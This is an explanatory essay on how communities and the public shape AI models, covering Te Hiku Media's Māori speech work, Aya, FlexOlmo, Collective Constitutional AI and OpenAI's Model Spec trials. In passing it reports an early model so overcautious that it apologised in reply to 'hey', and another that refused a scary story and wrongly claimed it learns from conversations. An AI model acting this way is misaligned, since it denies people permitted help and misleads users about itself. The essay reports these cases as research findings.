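Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, trains its own models, so it has more control over the learning layer than any of these projects. Five Māori iwi (tribes) own it collectively. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), Te Hiku Media's account of its own work, traces its digital projects to a 2013 meeting where elders and other native speakers passed two resolutions setting the direction.

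Te Hiku wanted software that could transcribe its archive of recordings in te reo Māori, the Māori language. Training it required speech with matching text, but few people knew the language well enough to transcribe the archive. Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) describes how Te Hiku instead had people read written sentences aloud. Te Hiku offered $5,000 to the community group that recorded the most. In ten days, about 2,500 people recorded 310 hours of speech, enough to adapt an open-source model to 86% accuracy. Te Hiku told contributors that they would still own their recordings and that it would act only as the recordings' guardian.

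Te Hiku's licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori word for guardianship. It has much in common with the CARE principles for Indigenous data governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, a people should collectively govern data about itself, whereas most data protection law deals with individuals.

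- **Collective benefit.** Any benefit from the data must flow back to the people it came from.
- **Authority to control.** Te Hiku doesn't release Māori data openly, and it decides requests for access according to Māori custom.
- **Responsibility.** Te Hiku answers to the five iwi and looks after the data without claiming to own it.
- **Ethics.** Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, lists the uses that the licence for Te Hiku's language software forbids, which include surveillance, tracking and mining Māori data.

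Outsiders use this software over the internet after signing a legally binding agreement. This protects Te Hiku better than the licence's wording alone, because Te Hiku hosts the model on its own servers and can stop providing it. The licence has been tested less. The Pulitzer Center reported in 2022 that no other organisation had used it and that people doubted whether it was enforceable, although Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* describes a government lab that made it the default for cultural content. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy.

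Te Hiku's control over its models has changed at least one of them. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes a new version of the speech model that addressed an old fault, in which text was lost when the speaker changed. The new version also had a lower word error rate, the usual measure of how many words a transcription gets wrong, and by that measure it was ready for release.

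Te Hiku's language specialists then read the transcripts and found that the model no longer handled a feature of the local dialect correctly. Northern speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h", so that *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo", but they spell it in the standard way. Earlier versions had transcribed such words correctly, but the new one sometimes spelled them as they sounded, turning *whakamua* (forward) into *haka mua*, which means nothing. The team delayed the model's release. It suspected that 930 hours of added English speech had caused the fault, so it rebalanced the training data by adding about 90 hours of regional Māori speech and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between the two languages. The error rate fell further, and the specialists approved the release.

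They didn't block a release over every fault. The same version confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that can begin a sentence, but the team was willing to release a model with that problem because either word could be grammatical. Two or three specialists on the staff made these judgements with the engineers. Neither the iwi nor the people who had recorded their voices voted on them, so this is control by a community's institution more than by its members.

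None of this protects Māori speech that is already online. In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Of those hours, 1,381 were in te reo Māori, according to *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023). Four people at Te Hiku objected in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, they ask who gave OpenAI the right to make something new from Indigenous data and then release it openly.

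People have little power to refuse the use of their data once a model has been released. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on Hugging Face, mmitchell proposed retraining Whisper without the Māori recordings. The reply was that only OpenAI could do this, because it had released the models but not the data. The suggested alternative was to suppress the output. Whisper chooses a language before it transcribes, and anyone running it can set the probability of choosing Māori to zero. This doesn't change the weights, and each person with a copy decides whether to do it.

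Communities have needed outside help to stay independent of companies like OpenAI. The New Zealand government awarded Te Hiku $13 million for its language platform in 2019, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media*, and Te Hiku bought its main computer at half price. Te Hiku is also an unusually favourable case, because it has a fairly large community and a language whose alphabet and sounds suit tools made for English. Other projects have fewer resources. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes a synthetic Māori voice whose developer wants three iwi, rather than the university, to be its guardians. A local company has donated one year of the computing needed to run it.

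### Aya as a test of inclusion

The Aya project took almost the opposite approach, with far more languages, open data and much less control for contributors. The research arm of the AI company Cohere organised it to improve how models follow instructions in languages other than English. Volunteers wrote questions and answers in languages they spoke fluently and corrected existing examples. *Aya Dataset* (2024) counts 204,114 pairs in 65 languages, from 2,997 people in 119 countries over eight months. (*Aya Model* (2024) gives 110 countries and describes a year-long effort.)

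The project was a considerable success at including speakers of different languages. The dataset covered 65 languages, and the organisers trained the model on 64 of them, 30 of which had little existing data. They left out Wolof, a West African language, because the model wasn't meant to cover it. Wolof speakers could therefore contribute to the dataset, but the model didn't learn from their work.

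The finished Aya model covered 101 languages and did better than two earlier multilingual models, mT0 and BLOOMZ, on most tasks. Aya and mT0 started from the same base model, which suggests that the difference between them came largely from the new training data. It is harder to say how much came from the volunteers, because the wider Aya Collection, made by reformatting existing datasets and translating some of them, has 513 million pairs, or about 2,500 for each one in the volunteers' dataset.

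Cohere released the next Aya model in May 2024. It covered 23 languages instead of 101, so that each would get more of the model's capacity. It therefore left out at least 42 of the volunteers' 65 languages. This may have been a good technical decision, but Cohere made it, and helping with the data did not give volunteers a right to object.

Because Aya's data is open, speakers of the missing languages can still train their own model, but they can't stop anyone else from using the data. Te Hiku rejects this arrangement, arguing that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open technology, while large companies have plenty.

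### Training without handing over the data

Federated learning lets people contribute to a model while their data stays on their own devices. A central server sends the current model to each device, which trains it briefly on local data and returns only the changes to the weights. The server then averages these changes and starts another round. Google has long used this method to improve the predictions of its phone keyboard, Gboard.

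In federated learning, the data may stay private, but the model belongs to whoever runs the server. Perry and colleagues contrast this with federated social networks, where each community runs its own server and decides what to host and whom to connect with. A participant in federated learning can only leave, and their earlier updates remain in the model.

Averaging can also work against small groups. Suppose one studio has 3,000 images and another has 1,000, and the server weights their updates by number of images. If the first studio's data would raise a parameter by 0.4 and the second's would lower it by 0.4, the parameter rises by 0.2 in the shared model, and the second studio has helped train a model that moved away from its style. Perry and colleagues leave open whether any current method could preserve such differences.

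Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, tried to make withdrawal possible by never mixing the contributions in the first place. FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, is a mixture of experts, a model in which a component called a router sends each piece of text to a few of several specialised modules. Developers normally train all the modules together. FlexOlmo's data owners each train one separately:

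1. The organisers train a model on public data and give every owner a copy.
2. Each owner duplicates part of the network and trains the duplicate on private data. The public original runs alongside it, frozen. Because every owner's module learns to work with the same frozen model, the modules also work fairly well with each other.
3. The owner produces a list of numbers, called a router embedding, that represents the subject matter of the data.
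4. The organisers combine the modules. For each token, the router compares the token with every embedding and gives each module a score. It picks the four highest and blends their outputs, giving more weight to higher scores. With only two modules, scores of 2 and 1 would produce weights of about 73% and 27%.
5. To withdraw an owner's data, the operator deletes that module and its embedding. The rest of the model needs no retraining.

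Deletion works because no other module learned from the withdrawn data. An optional last step makes this separation slightly less complete, because it adjusts all the embeddings together using public text chosen for its resemblance to the private data.

Shi and colleagues first tested a version with three private modules, for mathematics, code and educational text.

| Model | Average score on 24 tasks |
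|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| Best earlier method of combining separately trained models | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| All data pooled, same computing, half the data | 46.3 |
| All data pooled, twice the computing, same data | 51.5 |

The model that kept the data separate scored 3.7 points lower than a model with unrestricted access to the same data, but the unrestricted model also used twice as much computing. The full version, with seven private modules, averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Mathematics and code account for about half of that gain. Shi and colleagues report an overall improvement of 41%, but these averages imply about 24%.

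Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news but barely affected its performance on unrelated tasks. To test whether the private mathematics data could be extracted, the model was given the start of each of 10,000 documents and checked for whether it could reproduce what followed. It could for 0.7% of them, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never seen the data. For sensitive material, the paper recommends differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single record can affect the result.

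The embedding may also leak information. *MetaMoE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, argues that FlexOlmo's embedding discloses something about the private documents because it is an average over them. The risk is greatest for small collections, where each document has more effect on the average. FlexOlmo trains the embedding further before the owner shares it, so the final version may not be the exact average, but small communities still have reason to worry.

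Small communities would also struggle to take part. Training the public model on a trillion tokens took 512 processors three days. At that rate, training on an owner's 50 billion tokens would take about 1,800 processor-hours, and probably more, because two modules run at once. *FlexMoRE* (2026) adapts the design so that owners can contribute much smaller modules of different sizes.

The researchers simulated the private datasets with material they already had, including old Reddit posts, and didn't negotiate with any data owners. In a real version of the Reddit case, the "owner" might well be Reddit, leaving the people who wrote the posts with no more control than before. Withdrawal also depends on whoever runs the model. An owner can require it by contract if a single trusted operator holds the module, but not if the module is available for download, as FlexOlmo is.

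### Better data or more authority?

Community involvement could improve a model because it brings in better data or because the community uses its authority to make different decisions. Most studies measure only the first effect. FlexOlmo's scores measure the benefit of extra data, regardless of who controls it. Te Hiku cut its word error rate from 27% to 10%, but over the same period it also replaced the model's architecture and increased its training data from about 400 hours to 5,000. A company with the same recordings and engineers could presumably have reached the same error rate.

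Authority might still be the reason the recordings exist. A Māori data scientist on the project told the Pulitzer Center that only a Māori organisation could have collected so much so quickly, and contributors said they trusted Te Hiku to protect what they gave. This is believable, though the offer of a prize may also have encouraged people to contribute. OpenAI obtained over four times as many hours of Māori speech without asking, so a developer that wants quantity doesn't need contributors' trust if the material is already online.

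The delayed speech model is better evidence that decision-making authority matters, because the data and the model were the same whoever made the decision. Engineers relying on the error rate would have released the model, but the specialists stopped them. This is only one case, and Te Hiku's own staff reported it, giving examples of the dialect errors but no count. An outside expert in the dialect with the power to delay a release might have done as well.

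This effect would be fairly easy to study, since most projects train several candidate models before releasing one. Engineers could choose a candidate by benchmark scores while community representatives chose separately, and speakers from different regions could then try both without knowing which was which. If the two groups nearly always picked the same model, or speakers had no preference, community authority over releases would add little to the product's quality. That result wouldn't address Te Hiku's complaint about Whisper, which was about permission and would apply even if Whisper transcribed Māori perfectly.

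## Writing a model's principles by public vote

Outsiders can shape a model more directly through a constitution than through data, because developers train on the text itself and anyone who can read it can suggest a change. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology, tested whether ordinary people could write one. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the exercise in *Collective Constitutional AI* and believe it produced the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public.

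### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The team recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company and balanced the sample by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, which the company's tools didn't cover. It used screening questions to admit only people who had recently read news about generative AI and also discussed it with friends or family. Pilots without this filter had attracted spam and off-topic statements. The filter probably made the process workable, but it excluded people who may be affected by AI even though they take no interest in it.

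Participants used Polis, an open-source platform on which people vote on one another's statements. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes they could add their own statements, but they couldn't discuss anything with each other. The team supplied 21 initial "seed" statements because people in pilots without examples had not known what to write.

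Participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated alone, under criteria fixed in advance. It removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse, but also anything it considered irrelevant or technically infeasible. For example, it rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, mentions another rejected statement, a proposal to restrict people with criminal records from using AI. That proposal concerned access to the product, which the organisers had not put to a vote.

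Polis's software then placed people who voted alike near each other on a two-dimensional map and divided them into two opinion groups, with 708 and 386 members before the team removed invalid participants. The team ranked the statements by group-aware consensus and worked down the list until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number it had counted in Anthropic's existing constitution. It matched that length because it didn't know how a longer document would affect training.

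Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing two answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final list had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's constitution.

Huang and colleagues think the seed statements made little difference, because only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. However, nine of the 21 are recognisable in the final constitution, alone or merged with similar statements, and five of those nine were based on Anthropic's constitution. The team found that about half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, and some of that overlap may have come from the seed statements, although participants might well have proposed the same things unprompted.

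The public constitution puts more emphasis than Anthropic's constitution on objectivity, balance and accessibility for disabled people. It has no principle about non-Western users, although Anthropic's has three and the team had included a seed statement on the subject. This is a weakness of asking people in one country to write rules for a model that people use everywhere.

### How the consensus score works

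Group-aware consensus multiplies together the level of agreement in each opinion group. For a statement s and k groups, the formula is:

GAC(s) = P₁(agree) × P₂(agree) × … × Pₖ(agree)

Each P is the estimated probability that a random member of that group votes "agree" on the statement, so a "pass" lowers the score as much as a "disagree". The score runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose one group has 650 members and the other 350, and that 90% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller agree with a statement. Then 585 + 140 = 725 people out of 1,000 agree, a majority of 72.5%. But the statement's score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, below the study's cut-off of 0.723, so it fails. The formula protects minorities because it doesn't include group size. Since no factor can exceed 1, every statement that reached the cut-off had at least 72.3% estimated agreement in both groups.

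The score also falls as the number of groups rises, even if nobody changes their vote.

| Opinion groups | Score if 90% of every group agrees | Agreement needed in every group to reach 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.810 | 85.0% |
| 3 | 0.729 | 89.8% |
| 4 | 0.656 | 92.2% |
| 5 | 0.590 | 93.7% |

This didn't distort the American exercise much, because the team chose the cut-off to yield 95 ideas and would have lowered it if all the scores had been lower. It would matter if someone reused the 0.723 cut-off in a more divided population. Taking the kth root of the product would remove the problem, and other aggregation rules avoid it.

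Sampling error is a bigger concern. If the votes were spread evenly over the 275 statements, each statement received about 139, including about 49 from the smaller group. An estimate of 85% agreement from 49 votes has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, so chance probably determined whether some statements near the cut-off passed.

Most statements were uncontroversial, with a median score of 0.70. The statements that failed for lack of agreement across the groups included two opposites, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. A consensus rule leaves such questions out of the constitution, but they will still come up in conversation, and something other than the vote will determine the model's answers.

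### What the researchers decided

Anthropic trained two models the size of Claude Instant, one of its smaller models, using a method called Constitutional AI. A model first revises its own answers to fit the constitution and is then trained on the revisions. Next, a grader model picks the answer in each pair that better fits a given principle, and those choices supply the reward for further training.

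The team made some important decisions at this stage. Early versions of the model were so cautious about harm that they answered "hey" with an apology for their previous responses. The team corrected this by giving the harmlessness data less weight, and so in effect decided how cautious the model should be. It also used the same set of training prompts for both constitutions, which Anthropic calls "likely a mistake". A principle about disabled users, for example, can have little effect if it is relevant to hardly any of the prompts.

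| Stage | What participants decided | What the organisers decided |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Whether to take part | Which country to ask, how to balance the sample and whom to screen out |
| Proposals | What to suggest | The platform, the instructions, the 30-vote rule and the seed statements |
| Moderation | Nothing | Which statements to delete or reword |
| Selection | How to vote on each statement they saw | The grouping method, the consensus score and the limit of 95 ideas |
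| Drafting | Nothing | What to merge, the final wording and equal weight for every principle |
| Training | Nothing | The starting model, the human feedback on helpfulness, the prompts and the balance between helpfulness and caution |
| Evaluation and use | Nothing | Which tests to run and whether any product would use the result |

Participants read in the instructions that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", and they did, but only as advisers. The organisers were unusually open about their own part. They published the votes, the code and a list of their judgement calls, so others can at least check how those choices affected the result.

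Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, argue that no procedure avoids this problem entirely, because somebody has to decide who participates and how to resolve disagreements before any participant can authorise those decisions. That is true, but it doesn't justify every item in the table. It would have taken little extra work, for instance, to let participants approve the merged wording or choose between two drafts.

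### Two models with different constitutions

The two models shared the same pre-training data, human feedback, settings and random seed, so comparing them isolates the effect of the constitution much better than most studies of participation do. Claude Instant 1.2 served as a rough check that the training had worked.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
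| MMLU (knowledge and language understanding) | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score, see below) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

Changing the constitution does not appear to have reduced the model's general ability. The clearest gain was on BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't include enough information to answer it. The public model was less biased on all nine social dimensions, a difference Anthropic describes as clear but small.

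Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's emphasis on accessibility explains the large fall in bias about disability. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why bias about physical appearance also fell sharply, since no public principle mentions appearance. Another possibility is that the principles on objectivity made the model more likely to answer that it didn't have enough information, which is the right response to an underspecified question. With only one training run per constitution, it is hard to separate these explanations or to know how much the result would vary between runs.

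OpinionQA compares a model's answers to opinion surveys with those of various groups of Americans. Although the public model's rules came from a representative sample, its match with every political group was 2 to 3 percentage points lower than the other model's. This is probably because the public model more often declined to give an opinion, which survey respondents seldom do. The result isn't necessarily a failure, since people can want an impartial assistant without wanting one that shares their politics.

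Huang and colleagues report the harmlessness result inconsistently. Their table labels the scores "harmfulness", which would make the model with 22 points the more harmful one. Their text calls the same scores "harmlessness", which would make that model the safer one, but then concludes that people found it slightly more *helpful*. "Harmlessness" is probably right, since raters picked the answer they preferred and a higher Elo score means winning more often. If so, the public constitution made the model slightly worse at avoiding harm.

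Huang and colleagues call the difference only just statistically significant, while Anthropic reports no significant difference. It is small either way, since by the usual Elo formula a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. The scores can't show that either model is safe, because they record which of two answers raters preferred, not how often either model said something dangerous, and a score of 0 only means that a model did as well as Claude Instant. They also don't support the claim that public input improves safety, and if anything are weak evidence against it.

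None of the tests covered AI systems seeking power or resisting control either. Anthropic's constitution has more than ten principles on that subject, and the public one has only a few.

Individual answers differed in more interesting ways. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model said no and explained why, while the other model declined to take a view. The public model refused to tell a very scary story, apparently because one public principle is to choose the "least scary" response. When asked whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and said that more data made it smarter, whereas the other model correctly said that it didn't learn from conversations. A principle in favour of learning from mistakes seems to have outweighed several in favour of honesty. The researchers wrote their prompts to bring out such differences, so these answers show that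 the differences can occur, but not how often.

### Whether models follow their principles

Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely a model follows its constitution. Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built one in *C3AI*. They fine-tuned a small open-weight model, based on Llama-3-8B, on Anthropic's 58 principles. The fine-tuned model and the original each answered 300 test queries. For every principle, a separate copy of Llama-3-8B chose which of the two answers followed it better. If fine-tuning had worked, the judge should choose the fine-tuned model's answers well over half the time.

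On average, it won 45.5% of the time, slightly less than chance. Results varied widely between individual principles, including some with close counterparts in the public constitution.

| Principle in Anthropic's constitution | Win rate against the original model | Counterpart in the public constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Least threatening or aggressive | 62.7% | Identical wording |
| Recognises universal equality and fair treatment | 28.7% | Very similar |
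| Answers in a more friendly way | 25.7% | "Most friendly" |

Negative principles, which say what to avoid, generally did better than positive ones, which say what to aim for. Eight of the ten principles with the highest win rates were negative, and eight of the ten with the lowest were positive, although the very lowest, on ethical sensitivity, was negative. This is awkward for public constitutions, because over half of the principles in the American one are positive. Kyrychenko and colleagues also found that the odds of picking out the answer people preferred were about 27% higher with positive wording. Positive wording may therefore capture what people want better but be harder to train into a model.

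Fine-tuning did make the model safer by other measures. Its score for resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, rose from 0.447 to 0.580. A version trained on just 15 of the 58 principles, which the researchers chose using a statistical method for finding redundancy, scored 0.679. So a constitution can improve a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't follow each principle, and a longer list of principles isn't obviously better.

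These results don't transfer directly to the public model. Kyrychenko and colleagues never trained on the public constitution, and they used a smaller model and a simpler method that skips revising answers. All the training prompts came from a dataset about harmlessness, which may have made the model more cautious and less warm. The judge was also a small model that may have misinterpreted some of the more abstract principles.

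### Vague and conflicting principles

Some of the public's principles leave nearly all the judgement to whoever applies them. They tell the grader to choose the response with "the most good qualities", or the one that is "most worthwhile" or "most acceptable". Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chain of Alignment* that applying the first of these is itself a value judgement, which shifts power away from the public. In Collective Constitutional AI, that power went to the grader model.

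Conflicts between principles have the same effect. One public principle favours going along with questions "without filter" and another forbids helping with unlawful acts. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) applied the same principles to pairs of answers in two ways, with a language model as judge and by majority vote. The two methods agreed only 73% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Whoever chooses the method therefore has real influence over what a constitution means.

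Konya and colleagues propose that the public set objectives and experts write specific rules to achieve them. In their trial, about 300 Americans discussed how a chatbot should handle mental health questions, and GPT-4 drafted objectives from the statements with the broadest support. Seven mental health experts refined the draft, and about 300 members of the public voted on it. Support for the final sets of objectives ranged from 96% to 98%. The experts then wrote 9 to 27 rules for each of three types of question and estimated how far each rule would advance the objectives. A language model scored answers against the rules, giving more weight to rules the experts thought more useful.

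Its scores for 65 answers correlated strongly with the experts' ratings (r = 0.84). This is encouraging, but it mainly shows that the scoring reproduces the judgement of people like those who wrote the rules. The trial also didn't train a model on the scores. The near-unanimous support may again mean that people agreed on platitudes while the experts made most of the difficult choices.

Beltoft and colleagues would keep disagreements in the document. Their constitution marks each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined (deliberately left open by the drafters). A contested provision has a main version and at least one minority version, with a record of who supported each and why. The two failed American statements on liberty and the common good wouldn't yet qualify as contested, because the proposal requires the disagreement to survive informed deliberation, and the Polis participants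 never deliberated.

The minority versions would give later drafters a starting point and show whether the same group kept losing. It is less clear how the model should handle a contested provision. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that the model might present both views, follow the main version by default or refer the question to a person, depending on where it is used.

Beltoft and colleagues have tested the process only in a simulation, in which a 50-seat committee of developers and citizens voted on proposals from a population of 1,000. When developers held at least 75% of the seats, almost no harmful provisions got through, however many citizens acted in bad faith. But they assumed that every developer was honest, which largely guarantees this result. They also accept that a committee with so many developers leaves citizens with less power. Even when every citizen was honest too, the committee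 couldn't keep up, and on average 465 items were still waiting at the end.

### Community Models

The Collective Intelligence Project later offered the constitutional process to smaller groups. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* describes a web tool in which a community proposes and votes on principles through Polis and keeps those with high group-aware consensus. There is no fine-tuning. Each time a user asks something, the system:

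1. analyses the question in light of the community's constitution;
2. drafts an answer;
3. checks the draft against the principles;
4. revises the draft before showing it to the user.

This is far cheaper to set up than training, and a community can amend its constitution at once, though every answer takes more computing. Later research suggests the basic approach is sound. *Reflect* (2026) tests a similar cycle of drafting, self-criticism and revision, and reports that it helps models follow varied principles without harming factual reasoning, especially by reducing rare but serious violations. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to reason about whatever constitution it receives, including new ones. The drawback is that whoever runs the system can replace the constitution as easily as the community can amend it.

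Three of the communities illustrate what people asked for. Sri Lankan journalists wanted a model that worked in Sinhala, Tamil and English and explained technology policy with local examples. Nigerian digital influencers wanted help with privacy, misinformation and cultural respect, and preferred local solutions to outside intervention. Second Life Project was a group of people returning to society after long prison sentences. Its constitution required the model to always suggest talking to a lawyer before contacting a parole officer, because ordinary advice can put people on parole at risk. The Collective Intelligence Project doubts that outside experts would have thought of this rule. The inclusion argument relies on this kind of knowledge.

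All three groups finished their constitutions and got a working chatbot, but then hardly used it. The Collective Intelligence Project says this is because people mostly use chatbots alone and can get what they want from a commercial one by asking for it. Participants also tended to agree on abstract values, such as fairness, before working out where existing models failed them. The organisation now recommends starting from specific failures and comparing answers side by side. It also recommends using the process for systems that individuals can't choose for themselves, such as a school district's AI tutor, a hospital's triage software or a court's case-management tools.

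This advice fits the earlier point that switching models is a reasonable substitute for voting when a model affects only its user. It is still a hypothesis, since none of the three trials involved such an institution. A hospital would also have to agree to be bound by the constitution, and getting that agreement is harder than setting up a chatbot that nobody has to use.

### Public constitutions in released models

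As of December 2026, no developer appears to have trained a released model on a constitution written by public vote. However, Anthropic's 2024 model card for Claude 3 reports that the company added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution as a result of the American exercise. Anthropic chose which of the public's principles to adopt, and it adopted only this one.

Anthropic currently relies on its own constitution, which *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents as a description of "Anthropic's vision for Claude's values and behavior". OpenAI has surveyed people about its rules but wrote them itself.

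Apertus comes closer, because its makers asked Swiss residents about the charter. Hernández-Cano and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the Swiss AI Initiative planned to let other institutions and communities revise the charter.

In August 2026, the information company Thomson Reuters released the Thomson models, which their developers aligned to a document called the Public AI Constitution. A joint laboratory of the company and Imperial College London published the document and describes it as a shared public resource, based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and open to contribution and debate. The name could easily cause confusion, because anyone may read the document and comment on it, but the public did not vote on it. It gives safety and ethics priority over helpfulness, which settles a question that the American constitution left open.

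Thomson is still useful evidence about what a public constitution would need. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) changed the values of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models in two steps. They first found a direction in the model's internal activity that separated responses to politically sensitive prompts from responses to neutral ones, and edited the weights to suppress it. They then trained the model to prefer answers that experts or other AI models had rewritten to fit the constitution. Scores rose by about 75 points on a 100-point alignment scale, while general ability changed by no more than a point. The refusal rate for unsafe requests fell by 0.8 percentage points. According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), the weights of the smaller, 35-billion-parameter Thomson model are public.

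In 2023 Anthropic doubted that its team could have managed constitutional training without close help from the people who invented it. By 2026 a group of at most three dozen engineers and scientists could realign a large model as part of a project that cost about $40 million, with the larger model's final training run costing under $450,000. Most communities still could not afford such a project, but a government or a large public institution easily could. The alignment score covers much less than the constitution does. Five AI judges produce it by rating answers on disputed geopolitical topics, so a developer that promised to train on a public constitution would need many more tests to show that it had done so.

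## Public review of a company's rules for its models

Most developers already have rules for their models, so they can ask the public to judge those rules, which is easier for participants than drafting new ones. The results depend heavily on what participants see. The makers of Apertus showed people the articles of its charter. OpenAI has shown people several answers to the same request and asked which they prefer. Meta has brought people together for a weekend to discuss policies for its chatbots. OpenAI and Meta both kept the final decision.

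### Lessons from OpenAI's grants

In May 2023 OpenAI announced Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme that gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that some teams found people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more enthusiastic about how models behaved. An online survey may therefore overstate public approval of a company's rules. Most teams also struggled to reach people with little access to digital technology. The team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, held discussions in person as well as online, but speech recognition tools such as Whisper worked poorly for Tagalog and other local languages.

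Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. OpenAI suggests looking for deeper values that change slowly, or repeating the exercise often enough to catch real shifts. Some of the change was probably noise, since few people have a settled view on how a chatbot should discuss vaccines. Even so, one team's process produced guidelines for the United States that each had over 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans. But in every session, a few people thought it was wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and the majority outvoted them.

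*How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024) argues that OpenAI's brief narrowed the results. OpenAI asked for online processes with at least 500 participants and gave an example based on Polis, the voting platform used for Collective Constitutional AI. Nearly all the teams built something similar, and most produced general principles for a single general-purpose model. Only one, Inclusive.AI, sought out groups that representative samples tend to neglect.

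Moats and Ganguly would rather start with one community and one task. They held an informal focus group with teachers in Kolkata, who used ChatGPT to write quiz questions. The teachers didn't mind foreign examples, such as a sentence about a quick brown fox, though the researchers had expected complaints. But one teacher worried that if teachers across the country used ChatGPT, students would learn to predict the questions. This concern probably wouldn't have come up in a vote on principles, because the organisers wouldn't have thought to ask about it.

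The focus group was very small, and the researchers recruited the teachers through personal contacts. It is still good evidence that open discussion can reveal unexpected problems. But a chatbot used all over the world needs a default, and the focus group doesn't help much with choosing one.

Moats and Ganguly also report a sharper criticism from Marci Harris of the civic technology organisation POPVOX, who called exercises with nothing at stake "market research". The teams they spoke to were mostly happy with the programme and said OpenAI hadn't tried to steer them, but many had the impression that the company wasn't very interested in the results. In January 2024 OpenAI said it would set up a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its models.

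### Ranking answers against the Model Spec

OpenAI published its first full trial of such a process in August 2025. The trial concerned the Model Spec, the company's public rules for how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English, which excludes most of the world, but could explain their choices in their own language.

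Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 invented requests on subjects where people's values differ. One asked whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. In another, a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead asked how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants ranked four answers to each request and explained their ranking, but they didn't review the Model Spec itself.

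OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same four answers according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Four answers make six pairs, so if OpenAI counted pairs, the 80% figure means that people and the ranker put nearly five of the six in the same order. Random rankings would match on three, on average. It is hard to tell how much this agreement supports the rules, because the ranker had already learned from data about human preferences. OpenAI accepts that this probably affected how the ranker interpreted the Model Spec, and the ranker might have favoured the popular answers without any rules.

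A simple check would be to have the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec, or with some of the rules reversed. If agreement stayed near 80%, the figure would be very little evidence of whether people endorse OpenAI's rules. Some rules are also too vague to imply a single ranking. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which readers could apply in different ways.

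### From disagreement to new wording

The researchers tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes.

1. **Automated.** A reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes to the Model Spec. The ranker then ranked the answers again under the new text, and the researchers selected the changes that brought it closer to the participants.
2. **Led by a researcher.** A member of the team read through the responses and drafted changes. A reasoning model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or didn't address it.

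The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect hints of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But reading the rankings by hand gets harder as more people take part, and nobody can read hundreds of thousands of them. The automated method has a different weakness, which is that it selects whatever text makes one AI model imitate the participants' rankings, and people might dislike that text if they read it.

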